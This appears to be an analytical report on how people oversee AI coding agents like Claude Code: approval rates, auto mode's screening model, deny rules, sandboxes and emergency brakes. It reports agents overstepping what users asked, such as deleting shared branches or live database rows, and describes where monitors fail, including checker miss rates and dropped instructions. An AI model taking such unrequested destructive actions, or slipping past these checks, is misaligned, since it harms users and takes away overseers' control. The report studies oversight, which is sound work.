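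Users can also ask for a plan first. The agent then explores the code and proposes changes, but normally edits nothing until the user approves the plan. The user can approve it and let an automated check take over, approve it but review each edit, or send it back and say what to change.

### How often users refuse

The figures come from Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published in March 2026, and from the August announcement in which Anthropic also described its trial with 1,053 testers. They have different denominators:

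| What Anthropic counted | Result | Out of |
|---|---|---|
| Approved prompts, reported in March | 93% | Approval prompts |
| Approved prompts, reported in August | 97% | Approval prompts |
| Rejected plans, reported in August | 39% | Plans that the agent presented |
| Users with a standing permission for shell commands, June | 49.5% | Active command-line users |
| Sessions that began with checks bypassed, reported in August | 25% | Interactive sessions |

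The override rate for prompts therefore fell from 7% to 3%, but this may not be a trend. Anthropic doesn't give the period or sample behind either figure. Between the two reports, some users also switched to the automated check and stopped seeing most prompts, so those who still saw them in August may have been different people doing different work.

Standing permissions also remove prompts from the count. 5% of users allowed every shell command, and another 43% allowed programs that can run almost any code. If both are shares of all active users, as they seem to be, almost everyone who wrote a permission wrote a very broad one. The share of users with such permissions was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks. If users had instead allowed only harmless commands, the remaining prompts would have been riskier and the refusal rate should have risen.

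Anthropic argues that a 97% approval rate suggests many users click by reflex. The rate alone isn't enough to show that, but testers in Anthropic's trial approved most of the dangerous commands, which supports the claim.

Users seem to read plans, since they reject 39% of them. But the gap between 39% and 3% exaggerates the difference in attention. A plan contains many choices that a user might want to change, and rejecting a plan often just means asking for a revision. With a command to run the tests, the user only has to decide whether to allow it.

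### Approving each step or watching

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) compared new and experienced users of Claude Code. Blockchain News reports that new users let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users who had reached 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with about 5% for new users. A turn is the work the agent does between one message from the user and the next.

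People who turn off an AI agent's approval prompts may have given up control because they got tired of the prompts, or they may have found a better way to supervise, by letting the agent work and stopping it when it goes wrong. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* supports the second explanation, reporting that experienced users interrupt more often when something seems unusual. *The human in the loop illusion*, from the security newsletter Resilient Cyber, also concludes that it is too simple to say nobody reviews anything.

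The rise in interruptions per turn doesn't necessarily mean more interruptions per action, because experienced users' turns may contain more actions. Suppose a new user's turns contain 10 actions each and an experienced user's contain 30. Interrupting 5% of the new user's turns means 0.5 interruptions per 100 actions, while interrupting 9% of the experienced user's turns means only 0.3. The longest turn in a thousand went from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January, but Anthropic's captions don't show whether typical turns grew as much.

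New users also have less need to interrupt, since they can refuse an action at the prompt. A fair comparison would add refusals to interruptions for both groups. It would also follow the same people over time, because those who reach 750 sessions may have been more confident from the start. According to the study's full text, which The Greek Courier reprinted, Claude Code asked for approval of each action by default at the time, so some of the rise in automatic approval may just be users eventually switching to the setting they prefer.

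Watching an agent can replace approving its actions for only some errors. If an agent spends ten minutes fixing the wrong bug, a user who looks in after five can stop it and lose little. But a command that deletes a database may finish before anyone has read it. Watching also requires somebody to be there. Kai Zhou, an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro, usually has three or four sessions running at once and checks in when he needs to. He once left an agent working from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m.

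The February figures are therefore consistent with a real change in how people correct an agent's course, but they are not evidence that people would stop a sudden, irreversible mistake. An organisation could test this by counting how many of the harmful actions its agents attempted were stopped by a person before they took effect.

### The automated check becomes the default

In auto mode, a second AI model reviews the riskier actions in the user's place. Help Net Security's *Anthropic trims action approval loop, lets Claude Code make the call* reports that at first it was available only on Team plans, and only if an administrator approved. Anthropic then extended it step by step:

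| Date in 2026 | Where auto mode stood |
|---|---|
| March | Available on Team plans with an administrator's approval |
| June | Available through the Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds to customers who switched it on |
| 14 August | Default for individual and Team plans, while Enterprise customers had to opt in |
| 28 September | Default for terminal and VS Code sessions on every plan and provider |

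Auto mode thus went from opt-in to opt-out for Enterprise customers in about six weeks. Claude Code now starts in auto mode for their developers too, at least in the terminal and the code editor VS Code, unless the user or the organisation has chosen otherwise. Administrators can set a different default or turn auto mode off. Claude Code still starts in Manual mode for organisations that use Anthropic's configuration for HIPAA, the US health privacy law. Anthropic announced in October that most of its other Claude apps would make the same change for individual and Team plans, and that it would email Enterprise administrators before changing theirs.

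An auditor should check the setting itself instead of relying on a security policy written before September. That policy may state that developers approve each command, although the software no longer prompts them to. Anthropic had said it would notify Enterprise administrators before the change, but that doesn't guarantee anyone updated the policy.

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a similar mode called Auto-review, which hands final approval of borderline actions to a separate reviewer agent (Osmani, *Agentic Autonomy Levels*). Codex also has a Full Access mode, comparable to bypassing the checks in Claude Code.

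There seems to be no independent survey of what enterprise buyers demand from such agents or which settings they use. The closest evidence is *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), which describes three customers that Anthropic chose. At Nuro, engineers hated approving every step, but skipping the checks was too dangerous given the company's security and legal needs. A manager at the healthcare company Garner Health said it would be very dangerous to let employees build their own workflows without records of what the agents did. These customers wanted limits and records more than a prompt for every command, but Anthropic had no reason to feature a customer that wanted the prompts back.

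### Nadella's emergency brake

On 10 October 2026 Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, argued that companies should assume that any advanced AI model they use could be compromised (Constantin, 2026, *Nadella wants an emergency brake for AI models that may be compromised*). He reasoned that engineers can trace a fault in ordinary software to a particular piece of code, but nobody can trace a model's behaviour to its training data in the same way, yet companies let models handle sensitive data and take important actions. He therefore wants companies to treat a model like a powerful employee who may make mistakes or fall under an attacker's influence.

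One of his seven principles is an "emergency brake", meaning that an authorised person should always be able to pause or shut down a model during a task. The company, not the model's supplier, should decide what the model can reach and do. No model should check its own work, and every meaningful action should leave a human-readable record that nobody can alter.

This is a sensible answer to approval fatigue, because a brake doesn't require anyone to read hundreds of prompts. But someone has to notice the emergency. If an agent runs overnight unwatched, nobody will pull the brake unless an alarm wakes the person authorised to use it. Stopping an agent also doesn't restore what it has already deleted. Microsoft sells software for managing AI agents, so Nadella has a commercial interest in keeping the controls separate from the model, though that doesn't make the argument wrong.

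An assessor can test whether the authorised person is able to stop an agent by starting a long, harmless task and asking them to stop everything. Since the end of September, the Stop button in Claude Code's VS Code extension has ended only the current turn, and background agents keep running until the user stops them one by one. Until mid-October, quitting the terminal version in full-screen mode could also leave background commands running. Someone who had never practised stopping the agent might think it had stopped when part of it was still working.

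### Fewer and larger decisions

When people no longer read what they approve, an organisation can ask them to decide less often and about more at once. The best evidence that this can work is how users treat plans. At Nuro, Zhou reads the finished result. The overnight agent left him three pull requests, which are proposed changes to shared code that a person can inspect before accepting. He goes back to reviewing each action when the agent comments on colleagues' work. Auto mode also protects the decision about the finished work, because by default it blocks the agent from merging a pull request that no human has approved.

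Approving an agent's plan as a whole doesn't settle the details. In one case from Anthropic's incident log, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", meaning old versions of the code. The agent searched the shared server for matching branches and tried to delete them, although the user may have meant only the copies on one computer. A plan that just repeated the request would have looked fine, even though it left this unclear.

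Larger decisions, such as whether to accept a pull request, can also pile up. Anthropic reports that Team and Enterprise users who adopted auto mode produce about 25% more pull requests. If reviewers get no extra time, they have a fifth less for each one. The adopters weren't a random group, so auto mode may not have caused the whole increase, but a buyer should still check whether unread pull requests have just replaced unread prompts.

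### Limits set in advance

An organisation can also forbid the most dangerous actions, as trading firms do by capping order sizes. Claude Code enforces such deny rules in every mode, even when the user has bypassed the other checks. Nuro's engineers use them to block commands that delete a folder and everything inside it. A sandbox goes further by preventing the agent's commands from reaching anything outside a closed area.

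These limits don't depend on anyone's attention, but somebody has to maintain them. Anthropic describes sandboxing as safe but high-maintenance, because each new capability must be configured and tasks that need network access break the isolation. Garner Health's engineers found it tedious to maintain lists of approved commands by hand. When this work becomes a burden, people tend to loosen the limits, as the broad permissions in users' settings suggest.

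Rules about commands match the text as written, so they may also miss an action that takes an unexpected form. A limit that a user states in conversation is even less reliable. If a user tells the agent not to publish any code, the automated check will block attempts to publish it. But the software shortens long conversations to save space, and it can drop the instruction when it does. Anthropic recommends a deny rule for anyone who needs a guarantee.

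There are no published figures on how much harm deny rules prevent. The case for using them is based on how they work, which an assessor can check by trying a forbidden command in a test environment.

### Automated screening with referral to a person

Before auto mode existed, Zhou built a simple version of it at Nuro. A small model approved the agent's routine actions, about 90% of the total, and sent anything sensitive to a person. That person then had about a tenth as many requests to read, and each was more likely to matter.

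Anthropic's auto mode automatically allows most file reads and edits within the project and sends nearly everything else to the checking model. The checking model receives the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't influence what it approves. A fast first stage errs on the side of blocking, and a slower second stage reconsiders whatever the first flags.

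In Anthropic's March tests, the check wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by its own employees. It missed 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true share could be from about 9% to 30%. An employee had refused each of those 52 actions or somebody had flagged it later, so the sample left out harmful actions that nobody noticed, and the check may be worse at catching those. Anthropic has since revised the check.

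These error rates show why screening can help a reviewer. Suppose 5 of 1,000 actions are dangerous. The check would block about 4 of the 5, along with about 4 safe ones. If a person reviewed only the blocked actions, about half would be dangerous, instead of 1 in 200, so the person would have much more reason to pay attention.

Claude Code, however, mainly gives the person the power to allow actions that the automated check has blocked, much like a trader overriding a soft limit. When the check blocks an action, the agent usually looks for a safer way to proceed or asks the user. Claude Code brings back the approval prompts only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, though users can look through the recent blocks and approve one. In an unattended run there may be nobody to ask, so the action doesn't go ahead and the agent carries on. This process doesn't show the person the dangerous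 actions that the check let through. An organisation that wants people to stop particular actions can add rules that always force a prompt.

Anthropic also compared sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those in auto mode. An AI model graded the harm. Users chose their own mode, and some choose manual approval because the work is dangerous. Chad Kunsman, an engineer at the software company Gusto, leaves auto mode when working on live infrastructure and checks each step by hand.

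The percentages also leave out sessions that the safety systems didn't flag. If those systems flagged 100 of every 100,000 manual sessions and 300 of every 100,000 auto mode sessions, serious harm would be slightly more common in auto mode, at about 7 sessions per 100,000, compared with 6 in manual mode.

A count of blocks doesn't show whether the check works either. Gusto found at least one block in roughly 10% of its sessions, which Vorwerck presents as evidence that the check works. But at a false alarm rate of 0.4%, a session with 26 checked actions has about a 10% chance of containing a mistaken block even if the agent does nothing dangerous. Gusto would need to review the blocked actions to know how many were blocked correctly.

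Anthropic wrote in March that screening is much safer than skipping the checks but arguably a step back for someone who carefully approves every action. It still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves. Screening also moves authority from the developer to whoever writes the checker's rules. Anthropic supplies more than twenty default rules, which an organisation can change. The default checker is another Claude model, so it may share some of the agent's blind spots.

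### Dropping the claim of human control

Finally, an organisation can admit that no person approves individual actions. This would be accurate for the quarter of Claude Code sessions that start with the checks bypassed. It fits the EDPS's advice to treat a system as autonomous when staff rely on it heavily. It also saves the time people spend approving actions when their approval protects nobody.

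The possible harm from skipping approval depends on what the agent can access. In an isolated copy of the code, with no passwords or customer data, a mistake may waste only a few minutes of computing. On a company's live systems, an unapproved command could destroy data or publish secrets, and Anthropic calls bypassing the checks unsafe in most situations. An organisation may also lose a legal safeguard or a customer that depended on human approval, though that customer was relying on a check that didn't take place.

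An organisation that drops this claim can still approve plans, set limits and keep an emergency brake, and it can describe those controls accurately. It should also change whom it holds responsible. Kunsman told Vorwerck that "you're still responsible for what happens". That is fair to an engineer who chose the mode and knew the risks, but much less fair when the employer chose the mode and the agent ran a command that nobody saw.
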